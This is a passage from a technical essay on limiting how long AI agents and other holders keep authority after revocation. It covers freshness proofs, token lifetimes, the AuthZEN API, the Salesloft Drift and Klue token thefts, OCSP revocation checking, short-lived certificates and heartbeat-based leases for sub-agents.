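The order of the checks can sometimes solve the problem. Some facts can change only once. A token goes from valid to revoked and never back, so a check that finds it valid at 10:07 proves that it was also valid at 10:06. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, build this into a small logic for certificates, in which an issuer that vouches for a certificate at one time also did so at every earlier time. They concede that this inference is false for beliefs in general. They also recommend that certificate authorities never put a certificate on hold and later reactivate it, partly because this makes its past status hard to reconstruct.

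A service can therefore check the freeze first and the token last. If both checks pass, both facts were true at the time of the first check. This doesn't work for the agent's duty status and the freeze, because both can switch back and forth. Even if checks pass at 10:00 and 10:07, either fact could have been false in between. The service then needs a source that reports both facts as of the same moment, or how long each has been continuously true.

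### How a service can tell that an answer is fresh

A valid signature does not prove that an answer is recent. An attacker who recorded a signed "not revoked" answer at 10:00 could present it again at 10:11. RFC 9334, an IETF document from 2023, covers this problem for remote attestation, in which one machine proves to another what software it is running. It describes three ways to establish freshness, all of which also work for answers about authority.

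The simplest method is a timestamp. The revocation service puts the current time in its answer and signs both, and the publishing service subtracts that time from its own to get the answer's age. The same signed answer can serve many recipients. This method depends on both clocks. If the publishing service's clock is seven minutes slow, it reads 10:04 when the true time is 10:11. An answer stamped 10:00 then looks four minutes old, so the service accepts it under the five-minute cap, six minutes after the revocation. A fast clock makes the service reject good answers.

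A nonce, an unpredictable value used only once, removes the need for synchronized clocks. The publishing service sends a nonce with its question, and the revocation service signs the nonce together with the answer. Because nobody could have predicted the nonce, the answer must have been signed after the question was sent. If the publishing service starts a timer when it sends the question, the timer gives an upper limit on the answer's age. The timer must run at the right speed, but the service's clock doesn't have to show the right time of day. Each answer requires a live exchange, so the method fails whenever the revocation service is unreachable.

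Epochs are a compromise in which a trusted distributor sends everyone a new value at intervals, for example once a minute, and each signed answer includes the latest value. The recipient accepts answers that include the current value, and usually the previous one as well, to allow for delays. One answer can again serve many recipients, and nobody needs to know the time of day. But the recipient knows an answer's age only to within an epoch or two. If an attacker blocks the distributor's messages, the last value the recipient received still looks current. The recipient therefore needs a timer so that it can reject an epoch when no successor arrives in time.

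None of these methods proves that the revocation service looked anything up. It could sign a new nonce or timestamp together with an answer from its own hour-old cache. RFC 9334 allows a separate timestamp for each claim, so the recipient can distinguish the time the signer obtained a fact from the time it signed the message.

If the cap is *L* and the two clocks may differ by up to *e*, the service must reject anything that appears older than *L* − *e* to be sure that nothing older than *L* gets through. Software that checks tokens often does the reverse and accepts them for a short time after they expire. The standard for JSON Web Tokens, the usual format for signed tokens, permits this leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, so that small clock differences don't cause failures. If a service allows three minutes of leeway and its clock is three minutes slow, a five-minute token issued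 at 10:00 works until 10:11.

Krishnan and colleagues' formally verified timely properties hold only if the clock is accurate, because, as they note, linear temporal logic cannot express that a clock ticks at regular intervals. Their own design limits the number of uses instead, since a computer that works offline may have no secure clock. The server allows a certain number of accesses, and the member's computer must refresh once it has used them up. For agents, such a count limits how many actions rely on trust information, but not how old that information may be. An agent that makes 50 calls a second uses up 100 accesses in two seconds, while an idle agent could still have 99 left after a month.

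### Who should choose the limit

An issuer limits a credential's age by setting an expiry date, and the service that accepts the credential can also apply its own limit. Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that the accepting party should set the recency requirement, because it bears the risk of a wrong decision. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may require evidence of employment that is at most a day old. It can't get that evidence if the company publishes its list of revoked certificates once a week. Rivest concluded that periodic revocation lists are the wrong mechanism.

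Under Rivest's alternative, the requester must supply sufficiently recent evidence, most simply a newly issued certificate. A service could reply "your evidence must be at most a day old" and keep no record of the requester until it returned. The service doesn't have to search for revocation records, and it is harder to overload because it stores less.

Rivest also proposed dividing a certificate's life into three phases. The issuer first guarantees the certificate for a period, then expects it to remain good but makes no promise, and finally lets it expire. The release agent's token, for example, might be guaranteed from 10:00 to 10:05 and expire at 11:00. The agent could use it to read documentation at 10:40, but would need a new one to publish. The guarantee does not cover stolen keys. Rivest leaves those to a separate agency, which issues a signed statement that it has received no evidence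 of a compromise since the key was registered.

McDaniel and Rubin (2000) replied in *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"* that Rivest's objections partly reflect assumptions about the environment rather than features of the lists. They compared three settings and found revocation lists the most efficient method in some of them. They also designed a version that provides timely information on demand. Efficiency depends largely on who does the checking. Li and Feigenbaum point out that a list works well for a company server that checks many employees' certificates, because a single download covers them all, but poorly for a web browser, which has to download a long list to check a few sites.

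McDaniel and Rubin also disputed who bears the risk, according to Li and Feigenbaum. When a customer sends a credit card number to a shop's website, the customer's browser is the accepting party. But the customer has only limited liability for fraud, while the shop may lose its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum answered that a shop whose key has been stolen has already suffered most of that loss before any given customer is defrauded. They also noted that a shop or certificate authority can recommend a limit but cannot make the customer's browser apply it. An insurer that covers the customer can demand proof afterwards that the customer followed its rules, but only the accepting party can apply the limit during the transaction.

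This argument about enforcement is stronger than Rivest's argument about risk, at least for agents. If the publishing service releases a malicious version 8.2, much of the harm falls on the customers who install it, who have no part in the decision. The publishing service should still apply the limit, since it is the only party that can refuse. But it may have little reason to choose a strict limit, so the company or its customers may have to impose one by contract. The issuer can help by setting short expiry times, because a service that respects expiry can shorten the period of acceptance but not extend it.

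Li and Feigenbaum reduce the accepting party's check to two conditions: the current time must fall within the certificate's validity period, and the last confirmation must be no older than a limit, *dt*, that the accepting party chooses. A service that never checks for revocation in effect sets *dt* to infinity. How often the issuer publishes revocation information also limits the choice of *dt*. If the issuer publishes a new revocation list every hour, no service can reliably use a ten-minute limit.

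### Tokens and the AuthZEN standard

Many services still set *dt* to infinity for signed tokens, because they check only the signature and the expiry time. The facts in a token may also be older than the token itself. Suppose an authorization server copies staff and agent roles from a company directory every night at 2:00. If it issues a token at 10:00 with the role "release agent", that role information is eight hours old. If the agent renews the token at 11:00, it gets a new signature on the same information, which is now nine hours old. JSON Web Tokens have optional standard fields for the issue time and the expiry time, but none for the time when the issuer last checked each claim. A service cannot work out a token's age from the expiry time alone.

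A service that asks a decision point about each request avoids some of this staleness. In January 2026 the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, approved a common interface for these queries, developed by its AuthZEN working group (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) specifies that the service, acting as the enforcement point, sends the subject, action, resource and optional context. The decision point returns true or false and may add context of its own.

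The specification leaves the age of the information to implementers. How the decision point manages its stored data is out of scope. The enforcement point may itself supply facts about the subject or resource, and the decision point has to trust them. Evaluation requests have no standard field for the age of those facts, and responses have none for how long the enforcement point may reuse a decision. The specification's caching advice covers only the decision point's description of itself, such as its endpoint addresses. An enforcement point could therefore send a role from last night's directory copy, receive "true", and store that result for another hour without violating the specification.

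An enforcement point can put several questions in one message, but the answers may still rest on facts that were never all true at the same time. Gazitt and colleagues treat the questions as independent and let the decision point answer them one after another or in parallel. Nothing requires the decision point to use the same snapshot of its data for all of them.

The specification also provides only part of what is needed to prove that a response is fresh. The decision point may sign its response, which protects the content but does not show when the response was made. If the enforcement point includes a request identifier, the decision point must return the same one, as it would a nonce. But the identifier can be any string, and the specification recommends putting it in a message header rather than the response body. It does not require the identifier to be unpredictable or a signature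 to cover it, so the identifier alone does not rule out a replayed response.

Gazitt and colleagues distinguish a refusal, which is a successful response containing "false", from a failure of the whole request, which produces an HTTP error code. They do not specify what the enforcement point should do after such an error or a timeout. When only one question in a batch fails, the decision point returns "false" for it and may add the reason, so an enforcement point that reads only the decision will treat an undetermined answer as a refusal.

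An enforcement point could state its own age limit in the context, for example that no fact may be more than five minutes old. However, recipients must ignore fields they do not recognize, so a decision point that does not support the limit could answer "true" from day-old facts, and the enforcement point would have no sign of the problem. The operators of the two components therefore need to agree on a limit in advance. They should also require the decision point to return the time of its oldest fact, so that the enforcement point can refuse the action if that time is missing or too old.

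## How much a revoked agent can still do

A five-minute limit on the age of trust information may be strict enough for a person, but it allows far more harm from an agent, which can make thousands of requests in that time.

### Speed times lifetime

The exposure window is the time between the revocation of a credential and the moment it stops working everywhere. Suppose the publishing service checks only a token's signature and expiry time. An administrator who revokes the token can't stop it early, and it keeps working until its TTL runs out. The number of operations its holder can still carry out is at most:

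exposure = speed × TTL

The holder gets the full amount only if the token is revoked immediately after it is issued. If revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the holder gets half that amount on average.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates how many requests a person or agent can still make after revocation with a 60-second TTL. A person who makes one request a second can make 60, an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000, and one that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000. This difference is easy to overlook in practice, because a company that gives its agents the same token lifetimes as its staff may raise its exposure a hundredfold without changing any settings.

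The TTL in the formula is the longest time the service goes without current information, which may differ from the token's own lifetime. If the publishing service checks an hour-long token with the authorization server and caches each result for ten minutes, a revocation takes effect within ten minutes. If the authorization server reads from a copy that may be five minutes old, the delay can reach 15 minutes. The formula covers only the revoked credential. Tokens the agent derived from it and jobs the agent left in a queue can add to the total.

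### Four ways to end a credential

Parakhin treats revocation as a version of a problem in chip design. When several processors hold copies of the same memory location and one writes a new value, the other copies become outdated. A token is likewise a copy of a permission, and it becomes outdated when the permission is revoked. Parakhin considers four methods similar to those chip designers use for outdated copies and calculates how much a revoked agent could do under each. In the table, *v* is the agent's speed, *d* is the network delay and *c* is the time between checks.

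| Method | How the credential ends | Most operations after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Push | The authority notifies every holder at once | *v* × *d* |
| Check on use | The holder finds out at its next check with the authority | *v* × (*d* + *c*) |
| Expiry by time | The TTL runs out | *v* × TTL |
| Expiry by count | The holder has used it *n* times | *n* |

Pushing a revocation to agents is usually fast, but in Parakhin's version the authority waits for every agent to confirm, so one offline agent can make the process hang or fail open. Push therefore works best combined with expiry. The exposure is then *v* × *d* if the revocation message arrives and *v* × TTL if it doesn't.

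"Check on use" is a slightly misleading name, because Parakhin's agents check at intervals. A service that checked before every action, as strong stale safety requires, would have no interval *c*, and its exposure would come only from the short delay between each check and the action.

The last method limits what an agent can do after revocation by giving it a credential that works for a fixed number of operations. Parakhin credits the OpenID Foundation with proposing such credentials independently, and Krishnan and colleagues used the same method for computers without a secure clock. Suppose a credential is good for 50 operations and the agent has used 20 when an administrator revokes it. The agent can carry out 30 more before it has to ask the authority for a new credential, which the authority refuses because it has the revocation on record. In general, if a credential allows *n* operations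 and the agent has used *k*, it has *n* − *k* left, which is never more than *n*. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but can't carry out more operations.

The proof assumes the count is accurate. In Parakhin's published pseudocode, the agent keeps its own counter, which an attacker who controlled the agent could ignore, so in practice the service has to count. Counting is harder when the service runs on several servers. If five servers each keep a separate count, a 50-operation credential can be used 250 times. The servers can share one counter, which requires a network call for every operation, or they can split the allowance so that each server permits ten operations.

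### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin also simulated the four methods, measuring time in abstract units called ticks. In the main scenario, a single agent updates sales records at 100 operations per tick, and the authority revokes its credential at the start. The agent carried out 500 unauthorized operations with push, where the revocation takes 5 ticks to arrive; 2,400 with check on use, where the agent checks every 23 ticks; 6,000 with expiry by time, where the TTL is 60 ticks; and 50 with expiry by count, where the limit is 50 operations.

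These numbers are what the formulas give with these settings. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in the scenario was random. The exact match mainly confirms that the program implements the limits, though Parakhin takes it as confirmation of the limits themselves. Parakhin chose the delays and no real revocation took place, so the results are not field evidence. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the figure for check on use assumes a network delay of one tick, while the figure for push assumes five. With five ticks for both, check on use would give 2,800.

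Parakhin's central result, a 120-fold drop from 6,000 operations to 50, depends almost entirely on the settings. At 100 operations per tick, an allowance of 50 lasts half a tick, so a token with a TTL of half a tick would also expose 50 operations. To get this reduction, the agent with the operation limit has to renew 120 times as often as the agent with the 60-tick token.

Parakhin puts that overhead at 2%, because one operation in 50 requires a renewal. But each renewal takes a tick, in which this agent could have done 100 operations. If it stopped to wait for each renewal, it would work for half a tick and then wait for a whole one, which would cut its output to a third. It could avoid the wait by requesting its next allowance while it still had about 100 operations left. It would then hold both allowances at once, and its exposure would again depend on its speed.

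The other two scenarios better show when an operation limit helps. In one, ten agents in a chain of delegation each act about once every two ticks. The operation limit of 60 let through 32 unauthorized operations on average, slightly more than the 30 under a 120-tick TTL, while push let through 15. At that rate an agent takes about 120 ticks to use 60 operations, so the two credentials were nearly equivalent. In the other scenario, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 operations per tick, and monitoring software detects this and revokes its access. The agent carried out 16 unauthorized operations under a limit of 100, compared with 2,951 under time-based expiry. However, the TTL there was 3,000 ticks and the simulation stopped after 300, so no token could expire.

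An operation limit is most useful when an agent may run much faster than anyone planned for. If the agent's speed is steady and known, a shorter TTL is enough to limit what it can do after revocation.

### Where an operation limit falls short

Parakhin's limit holds for one permission held by one agent. If a company runs 200 sub-agents, each with its own allowance of 50 operations, together they could still perform up to 10,000 operations after revocation. To keep the total at 50, the parent agent has to take its sub-agents' allowances out of its own. It might give 20 operations to each of two sub-agents and keep 10 for itself.

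The usual rule of delegation, that each step may only narrow the permissions, doesn't limit what the agents can spend in total. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a user who gives a travel agent program a budget of $5,000. The program passes $1,500 of it to a sub-agent that handles flights, and also uses sub-agents for hotels, restaurants and local transport. If all four received $1,500, each grant would follow the rule, but together they could spend $6,000 unless somebody kept a running total.

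Their example is better than Parakhin's in one way, because it limits money rather than calls. Parakhin acknowledges that an operation limit restricts the number of unauthorized operations but not their effect, so an attacker could use the allowance for the most damaging ones. A single command can delete a database, and reading in bulk is nearly as bad. Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, returns up to 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026). At that rate, 50 requests could take 100,000 records. A limit on records, money or affected customers would track the harm more closely. When one operation is the whole job, as with publishing version 8.2, any allowance above zero is too high, and the service should check each request.

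An operation limit also doesn't make a credential expire, so a thief who finds an old one can still use its remaining operations. The credential therefore needs an expiry time too, and its exposure is then the smaller of *n* and *v* × TTL. With a limit of 50 operations and five minutes, an agent that makes 100 requests a second stops after 50 requests, and one that makes a request every minute stops after about five. Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials. Credentials with both limits would be safer for them.

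### The price of surviving an outage

A drawback of short token lifetimes is that agents need the authorization server more often and stop sooner when it is down.

If an agent renews its token halfway through the token's life, the token has at least half its TTL left when the server fails, so the agent can keep working through any outage up to that long. The table shows this for an agent that makes 100 operations a second, with one row for an agent that renews earlier.

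| TTL | Renewal | Outage the agent always survives | Operations exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 12 hours | 8,640,000 |
| 60 minutes | Every 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 360,000 |
| 60 minutes | Every 6 minutes | 54 minutes | 360,000 |
| 5 minutes | Every 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 30,000 |

If the agent renews at the halfway point, each minute of outage it can survive adds 12,000 exposed operations, whatever the TTL. Renewing earlier lowers that number. The agent that renews every six minutes survives a 54-minute outage with the same exposure, or about 6,700 operations per minute of outage, but it puts five times the load on the server. No schedule can lower the number below 6,000, the agent's operations per minute, because an agent that can work for a minute without hearing from the authority can also work for a minute after a revocation that never reaches it.

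Operation limits have the same trade-off. At 100 operations a second, an allowance of 50 runs out half a second into an outage, and an agent would need an allowance of 180,000 to last 30 minutes. Heartbeats, short signed messages that an agent must keep receiving to retain its authority, can shorten the exposure window, but any interruption in the messages also stops the agent.

Subramanian and Sengupta favor live checks. They think the extra delay is usually acceptable because network access is now so common. This addresses the objection about delay better than the one about outages, since the checking service can fail while the network is working.

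A long TTL combined with pushed revocation messages is a reasonable compromise for less dangerous permissions. A revocation takes effect as soon as the message arrives, so the long TTL matters only if the message doesn't get through. However, one failure can block both renewals and revocations, and an attacker may be able to cause it.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, made by the sales software firm Salesloft. Drift held a token for each customer's Salesforce account so it could read and update records there. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruders had access to the company's code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

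The investigators' report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to between August 8 and at least August 18. Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations and that the thieves had automated the thefts with a Python program. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid, and the thieves exploited no flaw in the platform.

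It is less clear how long the tokens had been valid, because neither Larsen and colleagues nor Salesloft give their issue dates. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that many dated from months earlier, but Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta and was not one of the investigators. The claim is plausible given how Salesforce handles refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. According to an older version of Salesforce's developer guide, a refresh token works by default until a user or administrator revokes it. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends limits of 90 days for refresh tokens and 15 minutes for access tokens. Under the 90-day limit, a refresh token issued just before the theft began would still have been valid when it ended.

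Revocation came in stages:

- On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft's notice asked customers to reconnect the two products, but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported, it did not say that anyone had stolen the tokens.
- On August 28, the investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a few Google accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, 19 days after that first use. Drift worked with 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop, so the August 20 revocation had covered only part of the problem.
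- Salesloft later replaced the keys that Drift used to identify itself to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, and they had to revoke each key themselves at the service that had issued it.
- On September 5, Salesloft took Drift offline altogether. It brought the product back on September 16 and restored the connections to other tools gradually.

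All the known thefts from Salesforce happened before August 20, so spreading the revocation faster would not have prevented any of them. The exposure formula counts time from the revocation, so it leaves out the delay between the token's theft and the revocation, when the data was taken. Expiry can help during that delay because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft, but it fails if the thief can renew access. With a stolen refresh token, a thief can keep getting 15-minute access tokens for as long as the refresh token lasts. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) therefore recommends both short lifetimes and tokens that work only for a holder who can prove possession of a secret key or who connects from a trusted device.

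An operation limit might also have done little to stop the theft from one victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Its timeline (Cloudflare, 2025) lists fewer than 20 requests by the thieves to its Salesforce account between August 12 and 17. Most were small queries to learn what the account contained. On August 17 the thieves logged in at 11:11:23 and started one bulk job, which copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. By 11:15:42 they had deleted the job to try to hide what they had done. A limit of 50 operations would have allowed every listed request, and a five-minute token issued at that last login would have outlasted the job. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23 and then found that the stolen text contained 104 of its own API tokens, which customers could have pasted into support requests. Revoking Drift's tokens had no effect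 on these, so Cloudflare had to replace them separately, though it found no sign that anyone had misused them.

A similar theft in June 2026 hit Klue, a company whose market research product connects to its customers' sales systems. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, lists nine platforms for which Klue held tokens, including Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack. Klue reacted much faster than Salesloft had. Datadog Security Labs dates the first suspicious activity to June 11. Klue cut off Salesforce access on June 12 and revoked every customer's tokens on June 13. But the thieves had already copied enough data to start sending extortion emails three days later. They got in through a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never revoked after the prototype fell out of use.

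## Credentials that lapse unless they are renewed

The thieves who robbed Klue used a credential that nobody had remembered to revoke. It would have stopped working on its own if someone had needed to renew it every few days and confirm each time that the prototype was still in use. The web has been moving toward short-lived credentials since browser makers found that checking whether credentials had been revoked did not work.

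### Why browsers carried on without an answer

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate for its public key. If a thief copies the matching secret key, the site's owner can have the certificate authority revoke the certificate. But revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, which in the early 2010s could have years left before it expired. Browsers therefore used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the certificate authority about that certificate and receive a signed answer, typically valid for a few days.

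If the OCSP query got no answer, browsers accepted the certificate anyway. Web engineers call this soft-fail (failing open) and the alternative hard-fail (failing closed). ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compares the soft-fail check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A later post, ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), explains why soft-fail gives almost no protection. To use a stolen key, a thief has to get between the victim and the website, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi network in a café. From there the thief controls the victim's traffic and can drop the OCSP query, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

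Some attackers can redirect a website's traffic but can't block the victim's queries. They can still save a "good" OCSP answer from before the revocation and present it with the certificate, because OCSP answers stay valid for days. They can also get a new certificate, because a certificate authority tests whether an applicant controls the site, and an attacker who is redirecting the site's traffic can pass that test.

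Browser makers still had good reasons not to refuse a connection when an OCSP check went unanswered. Hotel Wi-Fi often shows a login page over a secure connection and blocks everything else, including the OCSP server, until the guest logs in. A browser that insisted on an OCSP answer could never load that page. Ordinary network trouble would also have caused random errors on other sites. ImperialViolet (2011) warned that an outage at a single certificate authority could make huge parts of the web unreachable.

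OCSP servers were unreliable partly because browsers had been slow to adopt them. According to the security publisher Feisty Duck, certificate authorities got used to having no OCSP traffic and spent little on the equipment. When browsers did start sending queries, many servers performed badly, and browser makers decided to ignore the errors.

Soft-fail has some value when an attacker can deliver something without controlling the network. ImperialViolet gives the example of a signed program sent by email. The sender usually can't block the recipient's OCSP query, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder. The same applies when an agent downloads a malicious signed tool that an attacker has planted in a public registry. Soft-fail doesn't help the publishing service if the attacker can cut its connection to the revocation service.

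### Stapled answers, local lists and short lifetimes

In OCSP stapling, the website makes the query so the browser doesn't have to. The web server regularly fetches a signed answer about its own certificate and sends both to the browser. This removes a delay, and the certificate authority no longer learns which sites each person visits. But an attacker with a stolen key can leave the answer out, and as Chung (2018) points out, the browser may connect anyway.

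A marker in the certificate, called Must-Staple, closes this gap by requiring an answer with every connection. The site can fetch its answer days ahead, so a short outage at the certificate authority does no harm. However, few sites adopted Must-Staple. Let's Encrypt, a free, nonprofit certificate authority, found that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested it, and planned to start rejecting those requests on May 7, 2025.

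Browser makers can also distribute revocation information in advance, and Chrome's engineers announced in 2012 that they would push a list of revoked certificates to every copy of the browser. An attacker can defeat an OCSP query by blocking it at the moment of the attack. With a pushed list, according to ImperialViolet, the attacker must block every update after the revocation, which is much harder if the target moves between networks.

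The difficulty was the size of the certificate authorities' full revocation lists, which Mozilla's *CRLite* puts at 300 MB. Chrome's list is only 600 kB, but it holds about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Chrome's engineers had hoped to include just the important ones, such as those that follow a key theft, but this was hard because about half of all revocations have no stated reason.

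CRLite, the system in Mozilla's Firefox browser, compresses the whole set of revoked certificates into downloads that average 300 kB a day. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and looks up each certificate on the user's machine. Mozilla switched CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137, then announced in August 2025 that Firefox 142 would stop sending OCSP queries for the most common type of certificate. Moving 80% of the checks to CRLite also cut the median time to set up a secure connection from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

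With a local list, the browser always gets an answer, so an interrupted connection no longer forces it to choose between accepting and refusing. The answer may be stale, so a service that used a local list for agent tokens would still need to set a maximum age for the list.

By then OCSP was losing its official support. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules for web certificates, voted in July 2023 to make OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory. Its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) records that 28 certificate authorities, Google, Mozilla and Apple voted in favor and one certificate authority voted against. Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and the resources needed to run the service as another. At its peak earlier that year, the service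 handled about 340 billion requests a month.

OCSP remains in use outside browsers, and the IETF has updated the protocol's rules for large systems in *RFC 9919* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues). Under these rules, a client must reject an answer that has passed its stated expiry or doesn't have one. A client may send a nonce, but should rely on the time stamps if the answer doesn't include it, so an attacker can still replay a recent answer. A server that has no record of a certificate must return the error "unauthorized". This error means that the certificate's status is unknown, but a program could easily log it as a refusal.

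The same 2023 ballot lets certificate authorities leave short-lived certificates to expire instead of revoking them. These are certificates that last ten days or less, or seven days or less if issued since March 15, 2026. *SC-63* explains that ten days was already the longest an OCSP response or revocation list could remain valid. A browser that accepts a ten-day certificate without checking whether it has been revoked therefore relies on information no older than the rules already allowed.

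Let's Encrypt has offered certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, since January 2026. Its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* calls revocation unreliable and presents the short lifetime as a way to depend on it less. Subscribers have to opt in, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make these certificates the default. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the standard lifetime was still 90 days in July 2026 and is due to fall to 45 days by February 2028.

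Other certificate authorities have to follow, because in 2025 the Forum adopted a schedule that lowers the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* lists the steps: 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027, and 47 days by 2029.

The schedule also reduces how long a certificate authority may reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, eventually from 398 days to 10 (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). Renewal makes a credential safer only if the issuer checks again, and without this limit a certificate authority could keep renewing 47-day certificates using a check from the previous year.

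### Authority that ends by silence

A short-lived certificate is a kind of lease. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases to computing in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent. A file server lets a client keep a copy for a fixed term, and during that term no one can change the file without the client's approval. If the client crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the term to run out and then allows the change, without having to find out what happened to the client.

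When a permission is granted as a lease, an agent must keep obtaining fresh evidence that it may act, and its authority ends when that evidence stops arriving. Nobody has to deliver a revocation message, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking one.

Revocation messages can also fail without an attacker. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this on 16 cloud machines. An identity server sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it on to four gateways that controlled an agent's access to tools. In the faulty runs, one receiver confirmed receipt of the message and stored it safely, but a network rule blocked it from reaching its gateways. Those four gateways accepted all 112 of the 225 calls assigned to them, and every call changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 faulty runs and on a second set of machines.

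The 49.78% of calls that got through follows from how Liu and colleagues divided the calls between gateways, so it isn't an estimate of how often such faults occur. The test does show that the sender may have every reason to think a revocation has worked when it hasn't. In a further test, the same fault let a live agent make 344 calls after the revocation, which led to 145 changes. When the message reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls.

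If the identity server had also stopped issuing new evidence, gateways that required recent evidence with each call would have started refusing calls once the last evidence expired, even though the message never reached them. Someone still has to act to end a lease early, but they only have to reach the source of the renewals.

Leases for agents have to be much shorter than those for websites. An agent that makes 100 requests a second could make about 58 million before a 160-hour certificate expires.

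### Heartbeat credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a lease that lasts for seconds. The lease is designed for sub-agents that keep running after an operator has shut down the parent agent that created them. The parent sends its sub-agents a heartbeat at regular intervals, and a service accepts a request only if it includes a recent heartbeat.

Older lease systems, such as Google's Chubby, have a central service that tracks which sessions are alive, and other programs have to contact it to find out. Deochake's heartbeat is a signed message that any service can check for itself. In the release example, the release agent is the parent, the sub-agent that copies files is the child, and the publishing service checks the heartbeat. The process has four steps.

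1. **Creating the keys.** The release agent has an identity key. From it, the agent computes a separate key pair for signing heartbeats and a secret for creating its sub-agents' keys. It combines that secret with the copying sub-agent's name to get the sub-agent's own private key. It then issues a credential that contains the sub-agent's public key and a hash, a short fingerprint of some data. The hash covers the sub-agent's name and the release agent's public heartbeat key, which ties the sub-agent to this parent.
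2. **Sending the heartbeat.** Time is divided into numbered epochs, here of ten seconds each. In every epoch, the release agent hashes its public heartbeat key together with the epoch number, signs the result and sends it to all its sub-agents. The message is about 168 bytes long.
3. **Proving authority.** When the copying sub-agent contacts the publishing service, the service sends it a nonce. The sub-agent signs the nonce, the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature with its own key, and returns all of this with its credential.
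4. **Checking the proof.** The publishing service already has a copy of the release agent's public heartbeat key. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three epochs old, if the signature on the heartbeat or the sub-agent's own signature is wrong, or if the hash in the credential doesn't match.

The last step needs only the stored key and a clock, so the service can do it without a connection to any authority. If the service never obtained the key, it refuses everything.

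The printed algorithm for this step doesn't verify who issued the credential, which a working system must do. The hash in the credential covers only public information, so anyone could invent a sub-agent, compute the right hash and attach a copied heartbeat. A service that ran only this algorithm would accept the invented sub-agent. In Deochake's version for OAuth, the credential is a signed token, and the service verifies the signature before it runs the algorithm.

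The algorithm also rejects heartbeats that are too old but not those dated in the future. This matters because a parent can announce a shutdown by sending a special heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the software subtracts epoch numbers in the ordinary way, that heartbeat never becomes too old, so the sub-agent would keep its authority indefinitely after a message meant to end it. Deochake reports that the test software rejected future heartbeats, which suggests that it includes the check the algorithm lacks.

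### Where the 40 seconds come from

The exposure window has an upper limit:

exposure window ≤ freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error

The freshness window is the maximum age at which the service accepts a heartbeat. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and uses a 30-second freshness window, which gives 40 seconds if the clocks agree.

Suppose the release agent sends a heartbeat at 11:00:00 and an operator shuts it down immediately afterwards. The service counts age in whole epochs and accepts a heartbeat that is up to three epochs old, so it accepts this one until 11:00:40, when the fourth epoch after it begins. If the operator had acted at 11:00:09, just before the next heartbeat was due, the sub-agents would have had 31 seconds left. A sub-agent that has received every heartbeat therefore keeps its authority for between 30 and 40 seconds after the shutdown.

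Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, comparing 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. The gain falls to 7.5-fold against a five-minute certificate and disappears against a 40-second token. If the operator is equally likely to act at any moment, the hour-long token has an average of 30 minutes left and the heartbeat credential about 35 seconds, so the average gain is roughly 51-fold. Parakhin's 120-fold reduction also depended on the chosen settings.

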